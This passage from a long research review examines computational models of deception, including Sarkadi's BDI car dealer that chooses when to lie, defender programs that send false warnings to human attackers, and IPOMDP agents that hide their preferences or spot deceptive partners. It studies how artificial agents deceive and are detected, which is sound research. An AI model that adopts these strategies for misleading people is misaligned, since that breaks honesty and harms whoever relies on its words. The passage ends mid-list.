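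The model applies only under three conditions. First, the buyer must be aware that it lacks the answer, although the paper notes that a seller could also mislead a buyer who never thought to ask. Second, the buyer must not already have a view on the conclusion the seller wants it to reach. This excludes a buyer who has read a mechanic's report, so the model does not cover how a hearer handles a message that contradicts its beliefs. Third, the seller must have a model of the buyer's mind, because otherwise any false conclusion the buyer draws is accidental.

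The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The seller lists its possible answers, "the gearbox is sound" and "the gearbox slips".
2. It adds each answer in turn to its model of the buyer's beliefs and checks whether *q* follows. "The gearbox is sound" leads to *q* by the buyer's rule, and "the gearbox slips" does not.
3. For the answer that leads to *q*, it estimates the chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the buyer's trust in the seller, the seller's skill at reading that trust, and the seller's confidence in its model of the buyer.
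4. If the estimate reaches the seller's threshold, the seller gives that answer. The threshold is 0.75 for a cautious seller and 0.25 for a reckless one.
5. If the estimate is too low, the seller gives an answer that does not lead to *q*. With only two answers available, this is the truth.
6. The buyer compares its trust in the seller with its own threshold, which is 0.75 for a sceptical buyer and 0.25 for a credulous one. If its trust is high enough, it believes the answer. Otherwise it believes the opposite. It then applies its rule and decides whether the car is worth buying.

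Trust and skill come from a psychological theory of deception in conversation. The second step combines the two accounts of theory of mind, as stored beliefs and as simulation. In Jason, this takes a short rule that lets the program conclude that another agent believes *q* if that agent believes *p* and infers *q* from *p*. The program can also work backwards from *q* to find the missing belief that would lead the buyer to accept it.

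The paper's own example is also a car sale. A reckless dealer wants to sell an unsafe BMW to a sceptical buyer who will buy any safe car. Trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8, so the dealer estimates its chance of success at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. This is above its threshold of 0.25, so it says the car is safe. The buyer's trust of 0.8 is above its threshold of 0.75, so it believes the dealer and decides to buy.

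The first four steps don't depend on the seller's own belief about the gearbox. In the Jason version, the rule for a confident seller is to send whichever answer will lead the buyer to the wanted conclusion, whether or not the seller believes that answer. A seller with a good car would follow the same procedure and make an honest sale. The model therefore describes persuasion in general, and it describes deception only when the seller wants the buyer to believe something the seller thinks is false.

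### One set of numbers, four outcomes

Sarkadi and colleagues work through a case in which trust is 0.4 and skill and confidence are both 0.8. The seller's estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. A cautious seller has a threshold of 0.75, so it gives up on the deception and truthfully says that the gearbox slips. A sceptical buyer, whose trust of 0.4 is also below 0.75, believes the opposite, that the gearbox is sound. It concludes that the car is worth buying, as the seller had originally wanted.

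The outcome changes with the two thresholds, even though trust, skill and confidence stay the same:

| Seller | Buyer | What the seller says | What the buyer then believes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.75) | Sceptical (0.75) | The gearbox slips | The gearbox is sound | The truth misleads the buyer |
| Cautious (0.75) | Credulous (0.25) | The gearbox slips | The gearbox slips | The buyer learns the truth |
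| Reckless (0.25) | Sceptical (0.75) | The gearbox is sound | The gearbox slips | The lie fails |
| Reckless (0.25) | Credulous (0.25) | The gearbox is sound | The gearbox is sound | The lie succeeds |

Sarkadi and colleagues call the first outcome "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. The name fits only their definition of successful deception, which depends on whether the target reaches a false belief that the deceiver wanted it to reach, as the buyer has. They define deception itself as an intention to make the target believe something false, and the cautious seller no longer acts on any such intention when it answers.

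The reckless seller only narrowly decides against telling the truth, because its estimate of 0.256 is just above 0.25. If its skill were 0.78 instead of 0.8, the estimate would be 0.2496 and it would tell the truth too, which would inform the credulous buyer but accidentally mislead the sceptical one.

In this model, scepticism protects a buyer against some sellers and harms it against others. The seller's estimate is never higher than the buyer's trust, because the seller multiplies that trust by two numbers no greater than 1. A cautious seller therefore never lies to a buyer whose trust is below 0.75. A sceptical buyer with trust that low disbelieves everything, so a cautious seller always misleads it by telling the truth. A credulous buyer with the same trust of 0.4 would learn the truth from the cautious seller but believe the reckless seller's lie.

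A lie can therefore fail only when a reckless seller meets a sceptical buyer. In the other three pairings, any seller confident enough to lie faces a buyer who trusts it enough to believe the lie.

### Does the truth really mislead sceptics?

Sarkadi and colleagues evaluated the model by working out every combination of thresholds and ranges of values, and showed that it runs in Jason. Unintended deception therefore follows from the model's rules, and this result is only as believable as those rules.

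The rule for distrust matters most. Under it, a buyer who distrusts the seller believes the opposite of what it hears. If the buyer instead ignored the answer and remained undecided, hearing that the gearbox slips would give it no reason to think the car is worth buying, so the truth would not mislead it. The reckless seller's lie would still fail. Of the four outcomes in the table, only the surprising one, in which the truth misleads the buyer, depends on this rule.

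The rule also works only for questions with two possible answers. If the seller says that the car has done 180,000 kilometres and the buyer does not believe it, the buyer still cannot tell what the true distance is.

Believing the opposite of what a speaker says can make sense when the speaker is wrong or dishonest more than half the time, but only to a degree. If the buyer thinks the gearbox is equally likely to be sound or to slip, and that the seller tells the truth 40% of the time in either case, then after hearing "the gearbox slips" the buyer should give a 60% probability that it is sound. That is only slightly more likely than not and would hardly justify buying the car, but in the model the buyer fully believes that the gearbox is sound.

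A seller is also much more likely to hide a fault than to invent one. Suppose it reports a slipping gearbox 40% of the time when the gearbox does slip, and 5% of the time when the gearbox is sound. If the buyer again starts with a 50% probability that the gearbox slips, the seller's report raises it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. A buyer can distrust the seller and still believe it when it admits a fault, because the admission is against the seller's interest.

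To reason in this way, the buyer has to consider what the seller wants. In *A Belief-Based Approach to Measuring Message Acceptability*, da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata propose a framework in which whether an agent accepts a message depends on its own goals, its beliefs about the source's goals, the credibility of the information, and the context. A sceptical buyer of this kind could doubt the seller's praise and accept its confessions, whereas Sarkadi and colleagues' buyer has a single level of trust for everything the seller says.

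Unintended deception is still possible among agents that apply the cruder rule, and a programmer might well choose that rule because it is simple and always gives the buyer a definite answer. Sarkadi and colleagues warn that deceivers could deliberately mislead such sceptics by telling them the truth. The seller in their model cannot plan this, because in its simulations the buyer always believes what it hears. The seller would need to reason about how honest the buyer thinks it is, which takes a higher order of theory of mind.

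### Are trust, skill and confidence independent?

The product of three probabilities equals the chance of all three events only if the events are independent. Sarkadi and colleagues describe the seller's estimate of the buyer's trust as conditional on the seller's skill, but calculate it by multiplying the two numbers as though they were unrelated. A seller that is good at reading buyers probably also has a better model of what they believe.

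With the values 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, depending on how they are related. The cautious seller tells the truth across this whole range, so the example of unintended deception still holds. The reckless seller lies in only part of it. In the BMW example, where all three values are 0.8, the range is from 0.4 to 0.8. The reckless dealer lies throughout this range, while a cautious dealer would tell the truth at 0.512 but lie near the top.

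The model's treatment of skill is a more serious problem. A seller that is bad at reading buyers multiplies their trust by a low number, so it underestimates its chances of deceiving them and tends to tell the truth. Real misjudgements go in both directions, but the model excludes the seller that mistakes a suspicious buyer for a trusting one, lies and gets caught.

The estimate is also odd for this buyer. At a trust of 0.4, a credulous buyer always believes the seller and a sceptical buyer never does, so neither believes it four times out of ten. A seller that knew the buyer's threshold could do much better by checking whether the buyer's trust was above it, but the seller in the model has no information about the threshold.

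### A known mind and a given motive

BDI models are good at explaining why a deceiver chose one message over another for a particular target. Suppose a second buyer does not care about the gearbox but thinks that any car with only one previous owner is worth buying. The same seller, with the same goal, would now make a claim about the number of owners. Theories that treat lying as a yes-or-no choice cannot explain this difference. Sarkadi and colleagues contrast their model with a program by Hunter and others that searches for an announcement to make to several listeners at once. That program takes account of what the listeners know but cannot represent beliefs about beliefs.

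The models give less detail about why an agent wants to deceive. GOLEM gives the most, deriving the motive from a conflict over blocks or over help. In the 2019 model, the programmer gives the seller the desire to make the buyer believe *q*. That model also has no explicit penalty for being caught. Only the threshold reflects one, since a cautious seller thinks it wiser to be honest than to risk exposure. The authors choose the threshold values, 0.75 and 0.25, without deriving them.

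Suppose that a successful lie earns the seller *G*, a failed one loses it *L*, and honesty earns nothing. If the chance of success is *s*, lying pays on average when *sG* > (1 − *s*)*L*, or *s* > *L* / (*G* + *L*). A threshold of 0.75 then fits a seller that would lose three times as much from a failed lie as it would gain from a successful one, and a threshold of 0.25 fits a seller that would lose a third as much as it would gain. If a successful lie would earn $1,000, the cautious seller expects to lose $3,000 from a failed one and the reckless seller about $333. The apparent difference in character could therefore be a difference in circumstances, such as the size of the fine or the value of the seller's reputation.

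The models also assume that the deceiver already knows the target's mind. Sarkadi and colleagues provide no method for calculating trust, skill or confidence, and their seller starts with the correct rule for what the buyer will infer. In a longer exchange, the seller could learn some of this from the buyer. Sarkadi's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) puts the same kind of deceiver into dialogue games, in which agents argue and build models of their opponents.

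A deceiver that learns from the buyer can itself be deceived. In the Jason version, an agent that receives a statement concludes that the sender believes it, so the deceiver assumes that its target is sincere. A buyer could exploit this by saying that it will buy any car with a sound gearbox, when it has already decided to pay for an inspection whatever the seller says. The seller would add this false rule to its model of the buyer and plan its lie around it. The buyer in the 2019 model cannot do this, because it never simulates the seller's reasoning. Such simulation would also help a buyer detect deception, but Sarkadi and colleagues leave it to future work.

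## What do psychological theories of human deception add to agent models?

Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 belief-desire-intention model of a car dealer takes trust and skill from interpersonal deception theory and the way of choosing a message from information manipulation theory 2. It leaves out the mental effort of lying and the moment when a trusting target becomes suspicious, both of which psychologists have studied closely.

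### Skill, mental load and leaked cues

David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory describes deception as an exchange in which each side reacts to the other. Liars have to invent a story, keep it consistent and control their own behaviour, which increases their cognitive load, or mental effort. A high load causes leakage, meaning cues that contradict the deceptive message, such as a hesitation or a slip. Skilled communicators handle the load better and leak less.

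Sarkadi translates load into the number and complexity of the operations an agent must perform on its information, and skill into the computing resources it has for them. A seller's program that is short of resources might call the gearbox sound and, ten messages later, offer a discount to cover its repair.

There is good evidence that lying can take extra effort. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki et al., 2017) pooled 114 studies in which a total of 3,307 people answered questions at a computer. Lies took longer than truthful answers by about one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology.

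The evidence for leakage is much weaker. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates for 158 possible cues and found that many had little or no connection with lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from more than 24,000 people, who correctly judged whether others were lying 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Judges who rely on cues may also mistake an innocent person's nervousness for guilt, which psychologists call the Othello error.

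### Choosing what to say

According to information manipulation theory 2, which Steven McCornack and colleagues published in 2014, people produce lies the same way they produce any other speech. They build a sentence piece by piece, compare where the conversation is with where they want it to go, and use whatever information in memory gets it there efficiently. The speaker states only some parts of a meaning, and the listener infers the whole from them, as with the half-truth about the inspection in March.

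For a modeller, the important variables are which information the speaker puts into the message and whether the speaker alters it. According to the theory, lying is not inherently harder than telling the truth. If a buyer asks why the price has dropped twice, for example, the true explanation may be long and awkward, while the lie "the owner is moving abroad" comes to mind at once.

Most cues are weak, which fits this view, since a large and constant extra effort would presumably be easier to see. The theory would also predict slower lies in many of the reaction-time experiments, even though their results seem to contradict it. These experiments ask people simple questions and tell them when to lie, so the true answer is the easiest to retrieve. A fairer test would let people choose their own lies in situations where the truth is hard to explain.

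### Believing until something seems wrong

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) is mainly about the target of a deception. People normally accept what they hear without considering whether it is a lie. A trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that contradicts the message, can make them suspicious, and they then check more carefully. A buyer's program could work the same way, accepting a seller's statements until one conflicts with a stored record and only then paying for an inspection. In the 2019 model, a buyer's trust and threshold stay fixed.

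Bond and DePaulo's judges tended to believe the statements they assessed, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. They knew that some of the statements were lies, so these figures do not measure how people judge statements when nobody has raised the possibility of lying. Believing by default is also usually correct if lies are rare. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60% reported none, and 5% of respondents told almost half of the reported lies. These are self-reports, so the true numbers may be higher.

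Suppose 100 of every 1,000 messages are lies. Judges with these success rates would flag 47 of the lies, but also 351 of the 900 true messages. Only about 12% of the flagged messages would be lies, compared with 10% of all messages. The judges would be right about 60% of the time, whereas someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Believing everything is still a bad policy when a single lie is very costly, as it can be for someone buying a car.

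### What a modeller commits to

| Theory | Main variables | Is lying harder than telling the truth? | What a suspicious buyer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal deception theory | Skill, load and leakage | Usually, though skill helps | Ask more questions and look for slips |
| Information manipulation theory 2 | Which information the speaker selects or alters | Not inherently | Look for omissions and alterations |
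| Truth-default theory | Whether the target is in its default state, and what triggers suspicion | The theory is mainly about the target | Compare the message with its context and with outside evidence |

The choice affects which agents a model predicts will lie. If lying adds load, agents with more computing power should be better liars, and a buyer can expose one with little power by prolonging the conversation. If lying adds no load, extra computing power gives a liar no special advantage, and lies should be most common when the truth is awkward to tell.

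The 2019 dealer follows information manipulation theory 2 on this point, because it simulates the buyer's reaction in the same way whether its answer is true or false. Interpersonal deception theory would be more plausible in a longer conversation, because a lying program must also check that each answer fits its earlier lies, while an honest one can simply look up its beliefs.

Levine's truth-default theory combines easily with information manipulation theory 2, since truth-default theory mainly describes the target of deception and information manipulation theory 2 mainly describes the speaker. Truth-default theory fits less well with interpersonal deception theory, because Levine gives more weight to what people say in context than to how they behave while saying it. Modellers have also used variables from these theories in simulations of whole populations.

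### A target that learns from memory

None of the three theories gives a formula for how a target updates its belief after catching a deceiver bluffing. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021) supplied one in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, using a model of human memory. In their experiment, a computer program defending a network tried to deceive people playing attackers.

Each player took the role of an employee stealing data from company computers. The screen showed six computers, and two simulated security analysts each guarded one of them. For every computer, the player saw the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for a failed one and the probability that an analyst was guarding it. The player chose a computer, sometimes received a warning that it was guarded, and then either attacked or withdrew for zero points. After five practice turns, everyone played four rounds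 of 25 turns.

The program always sent a warning when the computer was guarded, and sometimes bluffed when it was not. If the reward is *R*, the penalty is *L* and the probability of a guard is *m*, it bluffed on an unguarded computer with probability *Lm* / (*R*(1 − *m*)). One computer had a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a 36% chance of a guard, so when it was unguarded the program bluffed 0.36 / 0.64, or about 56%, of the time. In 100 visits, a player would see on average 36 true warnings, 36 false ones and 28 messages without a warning. A player who attacked after every warning would gain 180 points from the false ones and lose 180 from the true ones. The designers assumed that a perfectly rational player, with nothing to gain on average, would withdraw.

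The researchers recruited the players online and paid them according to their points. On this assumption, players who received warnings should have attacked on 33% of turns, but they attacked far more often:

- **With warnings:** 98 players attacked on 79.4% of turns.
- **With warnings and the percentage of them that were false:** 96 players attacked on 81.1% of turns.
- **Without warnings:** 96 players attacked on 98.4% of turns.

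Warnings deterred some attacks, but players still attacked nearly three-quarters of the time after receiving one. They attacked about equally often after true and false warnings, as expected, since the two looked the same.

These results do not show that the players made bad decisions. In 100 visits to the same computer, a player who obeyed every warning would earn 28 × 5 = 140 points on average, and one who ignored every warning would earn 64 × 5 − 36 × 5 = 140. Total points did not differ between the three groups. The prediction of 33% depends on how players break a tie.

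Cranford and colleagues explain the players' choices with instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past experiences. They built their model in ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thinking. On each turn, the simulated player goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the result of attacking each computer from its memories of similar ones, and chooses the computer with the highest estimate.
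2. After seeing whether there is a warning, it recalls earlier attacks that followed the same kind of message.
3. It averages the points in those memories, giving more weight to recent and repeated experiences, and attacks if the average is above zero.
4. It stores both the result it expected and the result it got.

If we ignore random noise, a memory of something that happened once, *t* turns ago, has a weight of 1/√*t*. Suppose the simulated player has attacked after a warning three times. It lost 5 points one turn ago and won 5 points both four and nine turns ago. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the weighted average is (−5 + 2.5 + 1.67) / 1.83 = −0.45, so the player withdraws. If it had also expected to win 2 points each time and stored those expectations, the average over all six memories would be 0.77, and it would attack.

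Stored expectations thus produce a form of confirmation bias, in which a player who expects to win keeps attacking despite a loss. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing the stored expectations. The simulated players then attacked on about 49% of turns, versus about 79% for both the full model and people.

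The full model also reproduced the wide variation between players, and its average attack rate was typically within about four percentage points of the human rate. But the researchers had revised it after seeing how people played, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Simulated players attacked too rarely when they were given the percentage of false warnings. A version without this information matched people better, presumably because people had not used it.

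Players learned from the instructions that warnings could be false, so the experiment does not test the truth default. The model describes how their belief in the warnings later changed with experience.

### Timing the false warnings

A player who attacks after a false warning and wins has a reason to ignore the next warning. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to restore players' belief in the warnings by including blocks of ten turns with no false ones. The first block was always honest. Before each later block, the program used the player's record to estimate whether the benefits of honesty would outweigh its drawbacks.

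Suppose the program estimates that a player attacks after 70% of warnings. In an honest block of ten turns, one without bluffs, the player sees about 3.3 fewer warnings. The player would have obeyed 30% of these, so the honest block leads to about one extra attack. If 60 turns remain after the block, the program counts a third of them, 20, as turns on which a stronger belief in the warnings could prevent an attack. It therefore chooses an honest block if it expects this to lower the chance of an attack after a warning by more than five percentage points.

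In a test with 99 players, this reduced attacks, but the defender's score improved only marginally because the honest blocks gave players more opportunities to attack safely. About 44% of the players attacked on at least 95% of turns, and even repeated honest blocks did not deter them. The model accurately predicted the behaviour of the other 56%. Nearly 23% of the frequent attackers said they ignored the warnings. The tie in payoffs cannot fully explain this group's behaviour, because in an honest block, obeying the warnings on the computer described earlier would earn 320 points per 100 visits, while ignoring them would earn only 140. However, the players did not know which blocks were honest.

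The 2020 study of personalised signals also updated the model with each person's actual decisions. The updated model predicted 86% to 91% of their choices, depending on the round. This was a modest improvement, since always predicting an attack would have been right about 79% of the time. Cranford and colleagues used the updated model to design a personalised scheme that would also sometimes withhold true warnings. They tested the scheme only in simulation, where it reduced attacks by 2.7%.

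In a later experiment, reported in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) removed 30% of the scheduled warnings and added warnings on 10% of the turns that should have had none. The 101 players attacked less often than the model had predicted. Some players who had lost points when there was no warning became more cautious after seeing warnings, rather than after seeing none. The researchers then changed the model so that simulated players dwell on such an unexpected loss and remember it as if there had been a warning. The revised model fits the data but still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

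Research on human attackers has since moved towards more realistic tasks and a wider range of biases. In each experiment in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), 19 or 20 skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. This is much closer to real attacks than an online points game, although the samples are small. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) uses separate models of five biases, including confirmation bias and loss aversion, to infer which ones an attacker has. These biases are built in by hand, whereas in Cranford and colleagues' model confirmation bias results from how memory works.

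*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) concerns an earlier decision, whether an attacker engages with a possible trap at all. Its variables include belief and scepticism, but the experiments planned to test it had not yet been run. Cleotilde Gonzalez's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University lost a major project when the US intelligence research agency IARPA ended its programme on attackers' cognitive weaknesses as the first phase was finishing (DDMLab, 2025). By then the laboratory had found that people reasoned more deliberately about cybersecurity problems than about general ones, where they tended to rely on intuition. Biases measured in everyday tasks may therefore not fully apply to attackers.

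### One component or the whole system?

Sarkadi argues that most AI research on deception is reductionist because it isolates one component and leaves out the rest. Logics of lying leave out biases, theory of mind and degrees of trust. Models of strategy calculate costs and rewards but do not represent how an agent's knowledge changes. Experiments with people and machines usually study isolated encounters. He compares this reductionism to trying to explain thought through neurons alone, which the neuroscientist David Marr criticised.

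As an alternative, Sarkadi proposes DAMAS, a framework for analysing deception. Its three connected layers come from JaCaMo, a programming framework for multi-agent systems. The agent layer represents beliefs and reasoning, the environment layer represents the shared tools and resources that agents use, and the organisation layer represents roles and rules. Sarkadi wants DAMAS to help intelligence analysts compare explanations of a suspected deception, which is slow and tedious to do by hand.

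A model of fraud might need to combine the agent, environment and organisation layers. For example, a bribed car inspector knows about a faulty gearbox (agent), enters a false certificate in a shared database (environment) and violates a professional duty (organisation). A model of the inspector's beliefs alone could explain the lie, but not why buyers rely on the database or why the lie is a fraud.

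Simple models let researchers find out which assumption produces a result. When Cranford and colleagues removed stored expectations, the attack rate fell from 79% to 49%. The 2019 dealer model has only four pairings, whereas a framework with just five yes-or-no settings in each of three layers would have 32,768 combinations. Sarkadi accepts that isolating a process is a sensible way to study its properties, and wants to reuse existing models as parts of DAMAS. This is better than replacing them, provided researchers can still switch each part off. His hope that such a framework would "ensure bias-free intelligence analysis" is too optimistic, since its designers would still choose what to include.

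Sarkadi's paper proposes DAMAS but does not present a working version. Two years later, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), which Sarkadi co-authored, still listed strategic influence and deception among five main challenges for the field.

Sarkadi describes the 2019 dealer as a first attempt to integrate all three psychological theories, although the original paper names only interpersonal deception theory and information manipulation theory 2. A full integration would have to deal with the theories' disagreement about mental load. One option is to run the same simulated market with and without an extra mental load for lying, and see whether this changes how many buyers end up with a faulty car.

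## Does it pay to reason more deeply about another agent's mind?

The car dealer in Sarkadi and colleagues' 2019 model simulates its buyer's reasoning, but the buyer does not simulate the dealer's. Each further level of simulation would add one order of theory of mind and take more computing, so a designer needs to know how much an agent gains from it.

### From order zero to order two

*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) uses a bargaining example from Colored Trails to show what each order of theory of mind adds. In this board game, players use up coloured chips to move towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each unused chip earns 5. Two rival bidders, A and B, simultaneously propose a swap of chips to a trader. The trader accepts the offer that improves its own score more, picks at random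 if the two are equal, and refuses both if neither helps. Everyone can see the board, the chips and the goals.

Suppose A has zero-order theory of mind, so it does not know that the trader wants anything. It has only learned from past games how often traders accept each kind of offer. Two swaps would each raise A's score by 70 points, and A gives each a 12.3% chance of success. Each therefore has an expected value of 0.123 × 70 = 8.61, higher than any other offer's, so A picks one of the two at random. One would raise the trader's score by 55, and the other would lower it by 10. The trader would certainly refuse the second, but A cannot tell which one that is.

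B has first-order theory of mind, so it puts itself in A's place and works out that A will make one of those two offers. B could propose a swap that gains B 75 points and the trader 55. That offer fails only if A makes its good offer (a 50% chance) and the trader then picks A's offer at random (another 50%), so its expected value to B is 0.75 × 75 = 56.25. If B gives up one more chip, B gains 70 and the trader gains 60. The trader will prefer this second offer whatever A does, so its expected value to B is 70, and B proposes it.

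With second-order theory of mind, A works through B's reasoning and expects B to offer the trader 60 points. Both of A's earlier offers would lose to that. If A gives up its own spare chip, A gains 65 points and the trader gains 60, which ties with B's offer. A then has an even chance of being chosen, so the expected value is 0.5 × 65 = 32.5 points.

An agent cannot see how deeply its rival reasons, so in these models it keeps a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each order of theory of mind. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) gives an example with a learning speed of 0.6. A correct first-order prediction raises a confidence of 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.96, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.36. Confidence in a higher order rises only if that order was right and the lower ones were wrong. A second-order agent that meets a simple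 rival therefore learns to play like a first-order agent.

### Where the gain fades

The 2013 study matched agents against opponents one order below them in four games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an agent has mostly played rock in rock–paper–scissors, the simplest of the four. A zero-order opponent expects rock again and plays paper. If the agent has first-order theory of mind, it foresees the paper and plays scissors. A second-order opponent foresees the scissors and plays rock.

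Each match lasted 20 games, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 matches for every combination of learning speeds. First-order agents usually beat zero-order ones, and second-order agents beat first-order ones by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and lost on average if they learned quickly and their opponents learned slowly. Fourth-order agents had no advantage over third-order ones, and the faster learner usually won matches between them.

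With only three moves, deeper reasoning soon stops producing new predictions. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers added a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other. Third-order agents still won only narrowly, and fourth-order agents gained nothing. Matches of 50 and 100 games gave the same pattern, so the deeper agents' limited success was not simply due to too little time to learn. Theory of mind helped less in another version, where each move loses to two others, because even an agent that knows what its opponent expects cannot tell which of two replies the opponent will choose.

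Studies of bargaining games suggest a similar upper limit, but differ on how much first-order reasoning helps. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found that first-order reasoning already led to better trades in Colored Trails, with diminishing returns above the second order. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017) had agents bargain without full information about each other. First-order reasoning helped little, but second-order reasoning helped greatly because it let agents consider how to communicate their own interests.

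The benefit also depends on how predictable the environment is. In 2022, de Weerd and colleagues simulated games in which the board and goals stayed fixed, only the goals changed, or the board, chips and goals all changed. When everything stayed the same, theory of mind brought little benefit, since a zero-order agent could learn by trial and error which offers succeed. When more features changed, agents with theory of mind scored higher. A program that sells the same new phone every day may therefore learn enough from experience, while one that sells used cars with different defects has more to gain from modelling each buyer.

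### A buyer that hides its preferences

Agents in Colored Trails can win by predicting a rival without misleading anyone. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer that profits from misleading a seller. It uses an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), which models an agent that must act without seeing everything relevant to its decision. The agent assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, revises them after each observation and favours actions with the highest expected total reward. "Interactive" means that what the agent cannot see includes other agents' goals and beliefs and, up to a fixed depth, their beliefs about the agent itself.

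Each agent in the model assumes that its partner reasons exactly one order less deeply. Alon and colleagues start counting at −1, so their level 1 corresponds to second-order theory of mind in de Weerd and colleagues' numbering. The interaction has three stages:

1. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. It gains the value it places on the fruit, minus the distance walked.
2. The seller, which saw the choice and knows the distances, sets a price for each fruit.
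3. The buyer buys one fruit and gains its value minus the price.

The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Suppose a buyer values an orange at 9.5 and an apple at 0.5, and the apple is one step away while the orange is nine. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores the random element in the model's choices.

A zero-order buyer walks to the orange because 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 is more than 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A first-order seller infers that only a buyer who values oranges above 9 would walk that far, so it charges 9. The buyer pays, gains another 0.5 and ends with 1.

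A second-order buyer foresees this and eats the apple first, at a loss of 0.5. The seller wrongly concludes that the buyer values apples at more than 1. It now considers any value from 1 to 10 equally likely, so it maximises its expected income from the apple by pricing it at 5, which makes the orange 5 too. The buyer buys the orange, gains 4.5 and ends with 4. It has deceived the seller through an action alone, giving up one point in the first stage to do so.

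A third-order seller knows that a second-order buyer will take such a close apple whatever it prefers, so it ignores the choice and, in this example, would still charge 5 for each fruit. The seller avoids a false belief but does not learn what the buyer likes. If the buyer instead walks to the more distant fruit, the seller treats this as strong evidence of a real preference and raises the price. A fourth-order buyer can do little about such a seller. It mostly behaves like a second-order buyer and finds small extra tricks only when the two fruits are about equally far away.

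Alon and colleagues measured the concealment with mutual information, which here is how much seeing a buyer's choice reduces uncertainty about its preferences. If all preferences are equally likely, a zero-order buyer facing the distances in the example takes the orange 10% of the time, and its choice provides about 0.47 bits of information. The second-order buyer always takes the apple, so its choice provides none. In the full model, which includes random choices, second-order buyers also reveal much less than zero-order buyers, especially when one fruit is close. Fourth-order buyers reveal slightly less than second-order buyers in some settings.

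The buyer hides its preferences only because this leads to lower prices, not because it is rewarded for secrecy. The programmer of the 2019 dealer, by contrast, had to give it the desire to mislead. A conflict of interest and a model of how the other side draws conclusions are enough to produce the buyer's behaviour. Against the third-order seller, though, the same behaviour is closer to keeping a secret than to deception, since that seller draws no false conclusion from it.

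### When deeper reasoning backfires

An agent that expects its partner to be cunning can misread one that isn't. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, showed this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and the receiver either accepts the split or refuses it, which leaves both with nothing.

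The zero-order senders are either reactive or random. A reactive sender starts near zero, raises its offer after a refusal up to some limit, and otherwise tries to pay less. A random sender ignores the receiver and makes offers of any size. A first-order receiver soon works out which kind it faces. It refuses a reactive sender's low offers to get higher ones, but accepts a random sender's offers because refusing would not change the next one.

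A second-order sender exploits this by posing as a random sender. It opens with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4, which a reactive sender would hardly ever make, and then offers the minimum. A random sender is equally likely to produce any series of offers, so the later low offers do not make the receiver doubt its conclusion that the sender is random. A third-order receiver recognises the deception and obtains a better share.

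The same receiver does worse with simpler partners. It needs five rounds on average to recognise a random sender, compared with two for a first-order receiver, because it must first rule out a trick. It makes a more serious mistake with a reactive sender, because it assumes that its partner is either a second-order sender or a random one. The reactive sender's low opening offers do not fit a second-order sender posing as random, so the receiver concludes that they are random and accepts most of them. Since a reactive sender improves its offers only after a refusal, the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake.

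Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia may come from too much strategic reasoning about others rather than too little. The slow recognition of random senders fits this idea fairly well, but the loss to reactive senders fits it less well, because the receiver loses money by being too compliant, not by suspecting an attack. That loss also comes from a rigid assumption about how deeply partners reason. De Weerd and colleagues' agents can fall back on a lower order of reasoning when it predicts better, so they should avoid much of this harm.

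Suspicion also depends on noise. When Alon and colleagues made all the strategic agents behave more erratically, the third-order receiver no longer suspected a random sender of deception and instead mistook it for a well-meaning partner that made frequent errors.

### A defence that does not require deeper reasoning

A first-order receiver cannot work out what a second-order sender is doing, because its model contains no such sender. But it can notice that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, added an alarm to the standard model, named after the Hebrew letter aleph. In the ultimatum game, it works as follows:

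1. For each type of sender it knows, the receiver simulates 200 series of offers and the total reward that it would have earned from such a sender.
2. It compresses the real series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated series. A series such as 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 repeats itself and usually compresses more than random offers do.
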